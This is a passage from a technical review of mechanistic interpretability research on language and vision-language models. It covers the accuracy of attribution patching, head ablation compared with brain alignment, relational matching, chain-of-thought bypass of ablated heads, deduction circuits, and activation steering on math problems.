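Here p is a corrupted prompt, y is the correct answer, a(h, p) is the head's output on that prompt, and ā(h) is its average output on intact prompts. The gradient ∇P is the rate at which the probability of y changes with each coordinate of the head's output. Multiplying this rate by the change the patch makes to the head's output gives the effect the patch would have if the rest of the network responded linearly. One backward pass computes the gradients for all heads.

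The approximation is good for small changes but can be poor for large ones. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 2 percent and a patch raises its logit by 1 relative to the alternatives. The probability rises by 3.3 percentage points, but the formula predicts 2.0. If the patch raises the logit by 4, the probability rises by 50.7 points, but the formula predicts 7.8.

Pinier and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching in Llama-3.1 70B. Across heads, the Pearson correlation between the two methods was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation was 0.60. A few heads with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation weights all ranks equally, including those of the many heads with effects near zero. The two methods shared 95 percent of their top 20 heads, 90 percent of their top 50 and 91 percent of their top 150. Attribution patching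 therefore works well in this model for selecting the strongest heads, but not for ranking all heads.

### When the approximation fails

In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the linear approximation worked well for attention head outputs but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. Patching the whole stream makes a much larger change than patching one head, so the approximation is less accurate.

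In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe two ways attribution patching can miss important components. In one, an attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in a query or key, so the gradient is near zero even if the full patch would redirect the head's attention. Pinier and colleagues patched head outputs, which avoids this problem in the patched head but not in later heads.

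The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If they are 1.0 and −0.8, the true total effect is 0.2, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a quarter makes the estimate zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. They also recommend checking the highest-ranked components with exact patching.

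Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the main error from a Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to it, then

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder, for small enough δ.

Zhang and Wang found that H depends mostly on how later parts of the network respond, so correcting for the patched component's own nonlinearity doesn't help. In the example above, adding the second-order term raises the estimate for the small patch from 2.0 to 2.9 points, close to the true 3.3. For the large patch, the estimate is 22.9 points, still less than half the true value. They therefore divide large patches into several steps.

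For the five components with the largest effects in Llama-3.1 8B, attribution patching had an average error of 20 percent of the range of true effects on the name task and 53 percent on factual recall. A five-step correction reduced these errors to 4 and 49 percent. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching ranked head 4.11 of the name circuit 27th, although its true effect was the seventh largest.

Reliability also depends on the model and the component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimated effects of connections explained only 27 percent of the variation in the exact effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one of its two models (r = 0.089). So the close agreement in Llama-3.1 70B doesn't guarantee similar accuracy in the other 16 models.

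Averaging over more prompts may not remove attribution patching's errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a component's errors tend to have the same sign on different prompts, so they don't cancel out. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error. Because the errors are consistent, exact measurements on a few prompts can predict a component's error on others. Corrections based on these predictions cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual recall.

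### Brain scores and patching scores

Across the 17 models (3 to 72 billion parameters), the Spearman correlation between brain and patching scores averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.077. This correlation uses the full ranking of heads, where attribution patching is least accurate. But if the patching errors are unrelated to the brain scores, a rank agreement of 0.60 would shrink a real correlation by only about 40 percent, so a strong one would still be visible. In Llama-3.1 70B, where the researchers also ran exact patching, the correlation was 0.03.

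Noise in the EEG matrix is a greater concern. It would weaken the relation between brain scores and any other measure, and testing more models doesn't reduce the noise because all the models are compared with the same matrix.

Brain scores correlated slightly better with concept scores, averaging 0.10 but ranging from −0.20 to 0.33. The correlation was positive in every Llama model and every base Qwen model, and negative in Phi-4 and every instruction-tuned Qwen model. A match with this EEG matrix therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a head represents the abstract pattern.

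### Removing heads in order

Pinier and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively from each model, starting with the highest-ranked head and setting outputs to zero at every token. They measured accuracy on 200 multiple-choice prompts. For comparison, they removed heads in five random orders. The table gives the largest average loss of accuracy beyond random removal, and the percentage of heads removed at that point:

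| Heads ranked by | Largest loss beyond random (points) | Heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 | 12.5 |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5 |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5 |

Brain-aligned heads contribute to the answer. Over the first 30 percent of heads removed, removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did in 15 of the 17 models. The peaks in this extra loss aren't strictly comparable, though, because the extra loss can't exceed the accuracy that remains after random removal, and that accuracy falls as more heads are removed.

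Removing concept heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models. In the earlier experiments with concept vectors, patching such heads one at a time had no sizable effect, but the groups removed here are much larger than the few heads that make up a concept vector. In Llama-3.1 70B, 19.5 percent of the heads is about 1,000, and a group that large probably includes some function-vector heads. Removing concept heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did for induction heads, would show how much of the damage comes from this overlap.

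The function-vector heads seem to do more than identify the pattern. Removing the top 125 in Llama-3.1 70B lowered accuracy from 71.5 percent to below 25 percent, and removing 800 lowered it to zero. A model that had lost only the ability to identify the pattern could still score about 25 percent by guessing among the four options. An answer counts as correct only if it is the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, so the model may have stopped producing any of the options.

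### Novelty and repetition heads

To see what brain-aligned heads attend to, Pinier and colleagues took the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama-3.1 70B and grouped them by their attention to the seven visible items. Nine were novelty heads, which attend more to an item that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Seven were repetition heads, which attend more to repeated items. The other four had a mixed profile. They then averaged the attention profiles within the novelty and repetition groups to make a template for each, and compared every head in all 17 models with both templates.

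Novelty heads were about as common among the top 20 brain-aligned heads (44 percent in an average model) as among all heads (47 percent). Repetition heads were slightly overrepresented, at 23 percent of the top 20 and 17.5 percent of all heads.

Removing the heads that best matched the repetition template lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads. Removing novelty heads never lowered accuracy by more than 0.3 points beyond random removal, and when 30 percent of heads were removed, accuracy was 14 points higher than after random removal.

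Novelty heads also attended to the items that people looked at most, once the researchers subtracted the average attention to each position. The correlation with human gaze averaged 0.37, compared with −0.29 for repetition heads. Most of the agreement came from five patterns in which the only unrepeated item is also the correct answer. Participants may have looked at that item because it was unusual or because they had solved the problem, and we can't tell which from these patterns.

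In Llama-3.1 70B, Pinier and colleagues also tested whether repetition heads build the pattern representation found in concept heads. Removing the 130 heads most similar to the repetition template lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 65.0 percent, or by 11 of 200 prompts. The concept heads in later layers still arranged open-ended and multiple-choice prompts in similar ways, and the correlation between the two arrangements rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427.

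A classifier also identified the pattern from those heads with 100 percent accuracy in every condition, including one in which the model lost 15 points, so its accuracy could not reveal a partial loss. The similarity result is more informative because it shows that this representation doesn't depend on these 130 heads, though hundreds of weaker repetition heads remained and could have supported it.

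### Less damaging than random

Removing random heads can lower accuracy considerably. A random set of 800 heads in Llama-3.1 70B includes, on average, about 20 of the 125 function-vector heads, and removing just those 125 brought accuracy below 25 percent. Removing heads from a ranking that happens to avoid them will lower accuracy less than random removal does. Removing the top 800 novelty heads still lowered accuracy by 8 points, to 63.5 percent, while the median after random removal was below 50 percent. These novelty heads matter less than average, but the result doesn't mean that they do nothing or hurt the model.

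The attention profile describes how a head divides its attention among the seven items. It doesn't show how much attention the items receive in total or how much the head contributes. A head could match the novelty template while directing nearly all its attention to other tokens or writing a very small output. Attention weights must sum to one, so even a head with little influence has to attend somewhere.

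Location in the network also matters. The random sets contained the same number of heads as the ranked sets, but not the same number in each layer. If the top novelty heads lie in layers where removal does little damage, the comparison would reflect their location instead of their function. A smaller experiment in Llama-3.1 70B supports this concern. The researchers compared the 130 repetition heads with two groups from about the same layers:

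| Heads removed | Number | Accuracy lost (points) | Change in concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition heads | 130 | 5.5 | +0.026 |
| Novelty heads | 130 | 15.0 | −0.060 |
| Random heads matching neither template (average of five sets) | 25 | 3.8 | −0.017 |

Here, removing novelty heads did almost three times as much damage as removing repetition heads. It also reduced accuracy more than removing the 800 highest-ranked novelty heads did. The claim that novelty heads contribute little therefore holds for those that best match the template, but not for all heads with a similar profile.

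The repetition heads look weak in this comparison too. Removing 25 random heads did more damage than removing 130 repetition heads, measured by the change in the correct answer's log-probability (0.090 compared with 0.059). The finding that repetition heads matter more than random ones may therefore also depend on which layers the heads are in. However, the random groups excluded both novelty and repetition heads, so they may have contained more function-vector heads than an unrestricted random sample would.

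### Why patching and removal can disagree

The patching score and the removal experiment both measure causal effects, but they differ in almost every detail:

| | Patching score | Cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Corrupted, open-ended | Intact, multiple-choice |
| Heads changed | One | A growing group |
| New output | Average from intact prompts | Zero |
| Token positions | Last only | All |
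| Measure | Probability of the correct answer | Accuracy |

A head that works earlier in the prompt, like the symbol abstraction heads in the rule task, can be essential and still have a patching score near zero, because the score covers only the last token. Removing the head at every position would show that it is essential. A head can also have a high patching score but little effect when removed, if another head does the same job, as in the OR case described for the name circuit.

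Setting outputs to zero may also cause some damage that has little to do with the pattern. Replacing the outputs with averages would give a better estimate of how much each group contributes to choosing the answer.

Accuracy can also stay the same when the model's probabilities change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that even a large change doesn't affect accuracy unless it crosses the threshold between a right and a wrong answer. Removing a group of heads could therefore make the model much less confident without changing its accuracy.

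## Relational matching and deduction: direct answers and written reasoning

Most of the experiments so far measure an answer that the model gives immediately, often in a single token. A model can also write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Matching Object or Relation?* and found that three attention heads were necessary for direct answers but not for answers given after written reasoning.

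### Matching objects or relations

The study examined vision-language models, which turn patches of an image into vectors and process them together with the text tokens. The task comes from developmental psychology. The model receives two sample images, both labeled with a made-up word such as "XXX", and must identify which of two other images, A or B, is also an XXX.

Each image shows three objects that can differ in color and size. The samples share a pattern, such as small, large, small, the ABA form from the earlier rule task. The relational match repeats the pattern with a new shape and, where possible, new colors and sizes. The object match breaks the pattern but contains only objects from the samples. Neither choice is wrong, so Minegishi and colleagues report how often a model chooses the relational match. They present each trial with the candidates in both orders, so a model that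 always answers "A" chooses the relational match 50 percent of the time.

Among the Gemma-4 models, the rate for direct answers rose with size from 26 to 100 percent. Written reasoning often raised the rate, from 32 to 83 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 43 to nearly 100 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Four images at every layer

To see how a model represents the images, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of each image and computed the cosines between the four vectors, separately for each layer. They compared the six distinct pairs with two design matrices:

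| Pair | Relational matrix | Object matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, sample 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample 1, relational match | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 2, relational match | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 1, object match | 0 | 1 |
| Sample 2, object match | 0 | 1 |
| Relational match, object match | 0 | 0 |

The score for each matrix is Pearson's correlation over these pairs. The two matrices correlate at −0.5, so a layer that fits one perfectly scores −0.5 on the other. The relational matrix assigns 0 to the pair of samples, even though they share the relation, because they might look alike for other reasons. A layer that grouped the samples and the relational match equally closely would therefore score only 0.71. Changing that 0 to 1 made little difference to the layer-by-layer results in any of 14 models.

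In the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5, the object score was higher than the relational score in early layers. The relational score overtook it at about 45 percent of the network's depth in the 4B model and 30 percent in the 9B model. The 4B model chose the relational match in 77 percent of trials, and the 9B model did so in 89 percent.

In the 0.8B version, the object score was higher at every layer. Minegishi and colleagues say this fits with the model choosing the relational match 50 percent of the time, but a model that followed object similarity would choose it much less often. The model may favor the letter A, since they describe the 2B version as the smallest Qwen3.5 without this bias. The similarities between the images therefore don't determine the model's answer.

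In five of six models, the relational score's largest lead over the object score grew with the number of objects in each image. InternVL3-14B gives another reason for caution, because its lead barely correlated with the number of objects (r = 0.15), even though its relational choices rose from 10 percent with two objects to 83 percent with 20.

Shape is also a confound in these images. Objects have the same shape within the sample and within the relational match, but the object match mixes shapes. A model could therefore choose the image with uniform shapes and ignore the pattern. When the researchers gave the object match a single shape too, the choices of six models changed by less than 2 percentage points. This makes the confound an unlikely explanation for the answers, but the check didn't cover the similarity scores.

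### From layers to heads

RSA suggested that object features dominate early and relations late. Minegishi and colleagues then used activation patching to look for heads that affect the choice. In Gemma-4-26B, they ran a prompt with the relational match as image A and replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from a prompt where the relational match was image B. They measured the change in the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". A negative change means the head promotes whichever letter belongs to the relational match, and a positive change means it promotes the letter of the object match.

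The two heads that stood out were head 12 in layer 28, with an effect of −1.02, and head 11 in layer 12, with a large positive effect. This order agrees with the RSA results. In six other models, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network.

The experiment doesn't show that these heads compare patterns or objects. The two prompts contain the same images in a different order, which changes the letter of each candidate. A head that recognizes the shared pattern and a head that only passes on the answer "A" would both have a negative effect. Passing on the answer is a plausible role for head 12, which is in the second-to-last layer. Yang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in the rule task by patching between prompts with the same answer. A positive effect is also ambiguous because, with two options, suppressing the relational answer has the same effect as supporting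 the object match.

The RSA similarity scores also come from tokens at the end of the images, while patching changed activations at the end of the prompt. Patching therefore supports the order across layers, but not the claim that the model bases its choice on the measured similarities.

To test whether the relational heads matter elsewhere, the researchers used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Gemma-4-26B completed only about 23 percent of the grids exactly, so they scored the share of correct cells. Setting the three strongest relational heads to zero lowered this score more than removing three random heads, both in the 26B model (66 puzzles) and in the 31B model (80 puzzles). But the random heads came from all layers, whereas the strongest relational head in each model is close to the output, where removing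 a head might damage many tasks that don't involve relations.

### The bypass through written reasoning

The researchers also removed the relational heads of Gemma-4-26B on the matching task itself, using 30 difficult trials in both orders. These are the percentages of relational choices:

| Model | After written reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100 | 100 |
| Without the strongest head (28.12) | 100 | 86.7 |
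| Without the top three (28.12, 28.7 and 19.2) | 100 | 50 |

Without the three heads, the model's direct answers fell to chance, but it chose the relational match every time when it reasoned in text first. The model therefore needs these heads to match relations in one token. Testing only direct answers could have led a researcher to conclude that it needs them for relational matching in general.

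Minegishi and colleagues do not establish how the second route works. Writing may divide the task into easier steps. The model can describe each image, write down the shared pattern and name the image that fits. The text then contains the answer before the model has to produce the letter, and other heads can copy it. Backup heads in the name task compensated for missing heads within a single forward pass, but here the compensation can also pass through the words the model has written.

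A model that always gave the same letter would also score exactly 50 percent. If that happened here, the three heads may carry the choice of letter to the output, while the model compares the patterns elsewhere and can still do so after the heads are removed. Decoding the correct image from the last token just before layer 28 would help test this. Comparing the similarity matrices before and after the removal would not, because two of the heads are in layer 28 and can affect only the last layers.

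With 60 correct answers out of 60, the true error rate could still be up to about 5 percent, or higher if the two orders of a trial tend to succeed or fail together. The intact model was also already at 100 percent, so reasoning could not improve its accuracy. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the improvements from reasoning in weaker models use a separate route, but they tested the bypass only in this strong model. Testing it in Gemma-4-E2B, which rose from 26 to 84 percent with written reasoning, would be more direct.

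Two questions about the same picture can also depend on different heads. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models to give an object's coordinates and to state its position relative to another object. When heads were ranked by mediation effect, the two tasks shared two or three of their top 10 and three to seven of their top 50. Two random sets of 50 would share about two or three. However, removing the heads for coordinates also strongly reduced accuracy on relations, so tasks can share few top-ranked heads without being independent.

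### Heads inside a written deduction

Researchers can also patch the internal steps of written reasoning. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, gave four models problems with facts such as "A is true" and rules such as "If A then D". Solved examples in the prompt taught the models a fixed notation. Each line of a deduction names the premises used, the rule applied and the new fact, followed by an updated list of known facts. Premises in the examples follow breadth-first order, with earlier facts used before newly derived ones.

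The researchers first looked for tokens in correct deductions that the models gave a probability below 0.8. Most of these tokens determined which premise to use, whether to add another premise, or which rule to apply. Punctuation and derived facts were usually easy to predict.

For each decision, they built clean and corrupted prompts with the same structure, so every token had a counterpart. They then ranked heads by their average indirect effect on the probability of the correct token. They patched either at the changed text, to find heads that read the information, or at the token just before the decision, to find heads that use it:

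| Decision | What they corrupted | Role at the changed text | Role before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which premise to use | A fact | Read the fact | Select the premise |
| Whether to add a premise | The conditions of two rules | Read the conditions | Match conditions to known facts |
| Which rule to apply | The condition of one rule | Read the rule | Select the rule |
| Which premise comes next in the search | The search order in the examples | Read the search method | Follow the search method |

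Reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than decision heads. The decision heads that match conditions tended to come before the others. Rule selection depended on very few heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring one head raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points.

The role names come from the prompts and patching positions, not from the content of the heads' outputs. A head that carries the identity of any changed letter could therefore be labeled as reading facts, rules and conditions. Three heads in Llama-3.1-8B had all three reading roles. RSA could test whether their outputs distinguish a fact from a condition when both contain the same letter.

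Nguyen and colleagues applied path patching to pairs of the selected heads to find connections between them. For matching conditions, for instance, heads 11.12 and 12.3 influenced head 19.12. Judging by their formula, they let everything between the two heads recompute, which Wang and colleagues did not do in the name task. A link can therefore include indirect routes through other components.

They then set the top heads for the three decisions, together about 3 percent of all heads, to zero throughout the prompt and the generated text. The share of correct deduction steps fell almost to zero in every model, a much larger drop than after zeroing 3 percent of heads at random. Zeroing the heads for just one decision, about 1 percent of all heads, also did more damage than the random zeroing. They didn't zero the heads for following the search method as a separate group, so the evidence for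 that role comes from patching.

The damage also appeared on two established logic tests. Phi-4 scored 44.6 percent on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2 percent on ProofWriter, which has three. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to guessing, because the model kept the notation but no longer reasoned correctly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing the heads for one decision did about as much harm as removing random heads, but removing all three groups did substantially more, so the full set is not specific to deduction.

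Written reasoning didn't compensate for the missing heads in these models as it did in Gemma-4-26B. The share of heads removed was about ten times what removing three heads would take from a model with 1,024, and the written steps depend on decisions computed in the removed heads. The prompts also required a fixed notation, and a model allowed to write in ordinary sentences might have solved the problems another way. The results therefore show only what is necessary for deductions in this notation.

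### Correctness signals that reach the output

A model's state just before it answers can signal whether the answer will be right. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) found such a signal in most attention heads, but only a few heads were useful for steering the model.

They asked models to answer math problems without explanation and sorted the problems by whether the answer was correct. For each head, they calculated a direction θ of length 1 from its average output on failed problems to its average output on solved ones. They then scored the head by

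s = [W_Uᵀ(p₊ − p₋)] · [W_O σθ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ. W_O converts the head's output into a change in the residual stream, and W_U converts the stream into logits. p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of the first tokens of correct and incorrect answers.

Suppose "To" opens 60 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of incorrect ones, while "$" does the reverse. A head whose direction raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of "$" by 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.4. A head whose direction changes neither logit scores zero, even if it perfectly separates solved from failed problems.

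The score ignores any processing by later layers, so it can't fairly compare heads at different depths. Dutta and colleagues therefore chose the eight best heads from a few late layers and added a multiple of σθ to each one's output. These are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the average number of generated tokens in parentheses:

| Model | Direct answer (%) | Most decodable heads (%) | COMPASS (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
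|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 (93) | 73.8 (132) | 83.7 (143) | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2 (68) | 71.9 (45) | 89.8 (138) | 92.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4 (67) | 22.3 (52) | 88.0 (140) | 96.1 |

Steering the heads from which a classifier could best decode correctness helped one model and harmed two. On a harder set of 500 problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.8 percent without steering, 45.0 percent when the selected heads were steered and 41.1 percent when random heads from the same layers were steered. The gain from steering the selected heads was only 21 problems. Reversing the steering direction had a much clearer effect, lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 65.0 percent without steering to 46.8 percent.

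The token counts suggest that the heads can raise accuracy by making the model start a short written calculation. Asked how much milk 30 sheep give if half give 1 kg and half give 2 kg, the unsteered Llama answered "15 kg". The steered model began with "To find the total milk collected", worked out both halves and added them. The heads may therefore not contain the solution or even a judgment about it.

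In one Llama setting, the search for the best layers selected only the last layer. No attention heads come after that layer, so steering there can affect subsequent tokens only by changing which tokens the model generates. The steering strength in that setting was about 16 standard deviations, far outside the heads' normal range. The experiment is good evidence that these heads can trigger a calculation, but it doesn't show that they normally do. Starting every answer with "To" without steering the heads would test how much of the improvement comes from the opening word.

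### Patching over generated text

A single-token answer gives patching an obvious place to act and an obvious quantity to measure. Generated text has neither. Even one set of coordinates takes several tokens, so Liu and colleagues supplied the correct answer token by token and averaged the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each scored token. They measured the share of the loss caused by erasing the object that a patch recovered:

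(L(erased) − L(patched)) / (L(erased) − L(original))

With losses of 2.0 on the corrupted input, 1.4 after the patch and 0.5 on the clean input, the patch recovers 0.6 of the 1.5 difference, or 40 percent. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, it can hide an effect on one decisive token. The model also receives the correct earlier tokens, so the measure doesn't show whether the patched model could have produced them itself.

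Matching positions are hard to find because two pieces of reasoning rarely have the same length. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem with their fixed notation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) made a small Qwen model end both its direct and its reasoned answers with the phrase "The answer is". They took each head's output at every token of the reasoning and inserted it into the direct run just after that phrase.

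Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but patching the strongest heads together moved the direct answers toward the reasoned ones. However, a head's output recorded late in the reasoning may already carry the result of the calculation. Patches from a different problem also helped, though less, so the heads carry more than the answer to one problem. The study used 32 problems. Testing all heads at one token took about 30 seconds, so testing them at 100 tokens of reasoning would take about 50 minutes.

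The model can also correct earlier errors later in its written reasoning. Suppose a patch lowers the chance of a correct intermediate result from 90 to 50 percent, and the model later corrects half of these errors. Final accuracy then falls from 95 to 75 percent, so a 40-point effect on the step appears as a 20-point effect on the answer.

Models trained to reason at length often return to earlier steps. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such models and found attention heads in the middle layers whose attention moves through the reasoning as the model writes its final answer. These heads often moved along several stretches of reasoning at once, with breaks near words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the model checks a result or tries another solution. Changing activations at key reasoning tokens could reverse the answer, but changing those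 in only one stretch may have little effect if another stretch leads to the same result.

Keeping the text fixed is one way to prevent later repair. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) places the same response after two different prompts and matches tokens by their position in that response. Patching selected tokens, including line breaks and punctuation, shifted the model's predictions 2.3 to 8.1 times as far toward those for the other prompt as patching random tokens did.

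If the text is fixed, the patch can still alter the prediction at each token, but it can't change what the model writes and then reads. If the model continues freely, the result includes both the direct effect on predictions and the effect through the changed text, and one changed word can alter everything written after it. Researchers could remove the relational heads only while the model writes its reasoning and, in a separate test, only when it gives the final letter. Supplying the intact model's reasoning in the second test would show whether the written text is enough for the model to answer without those heads.
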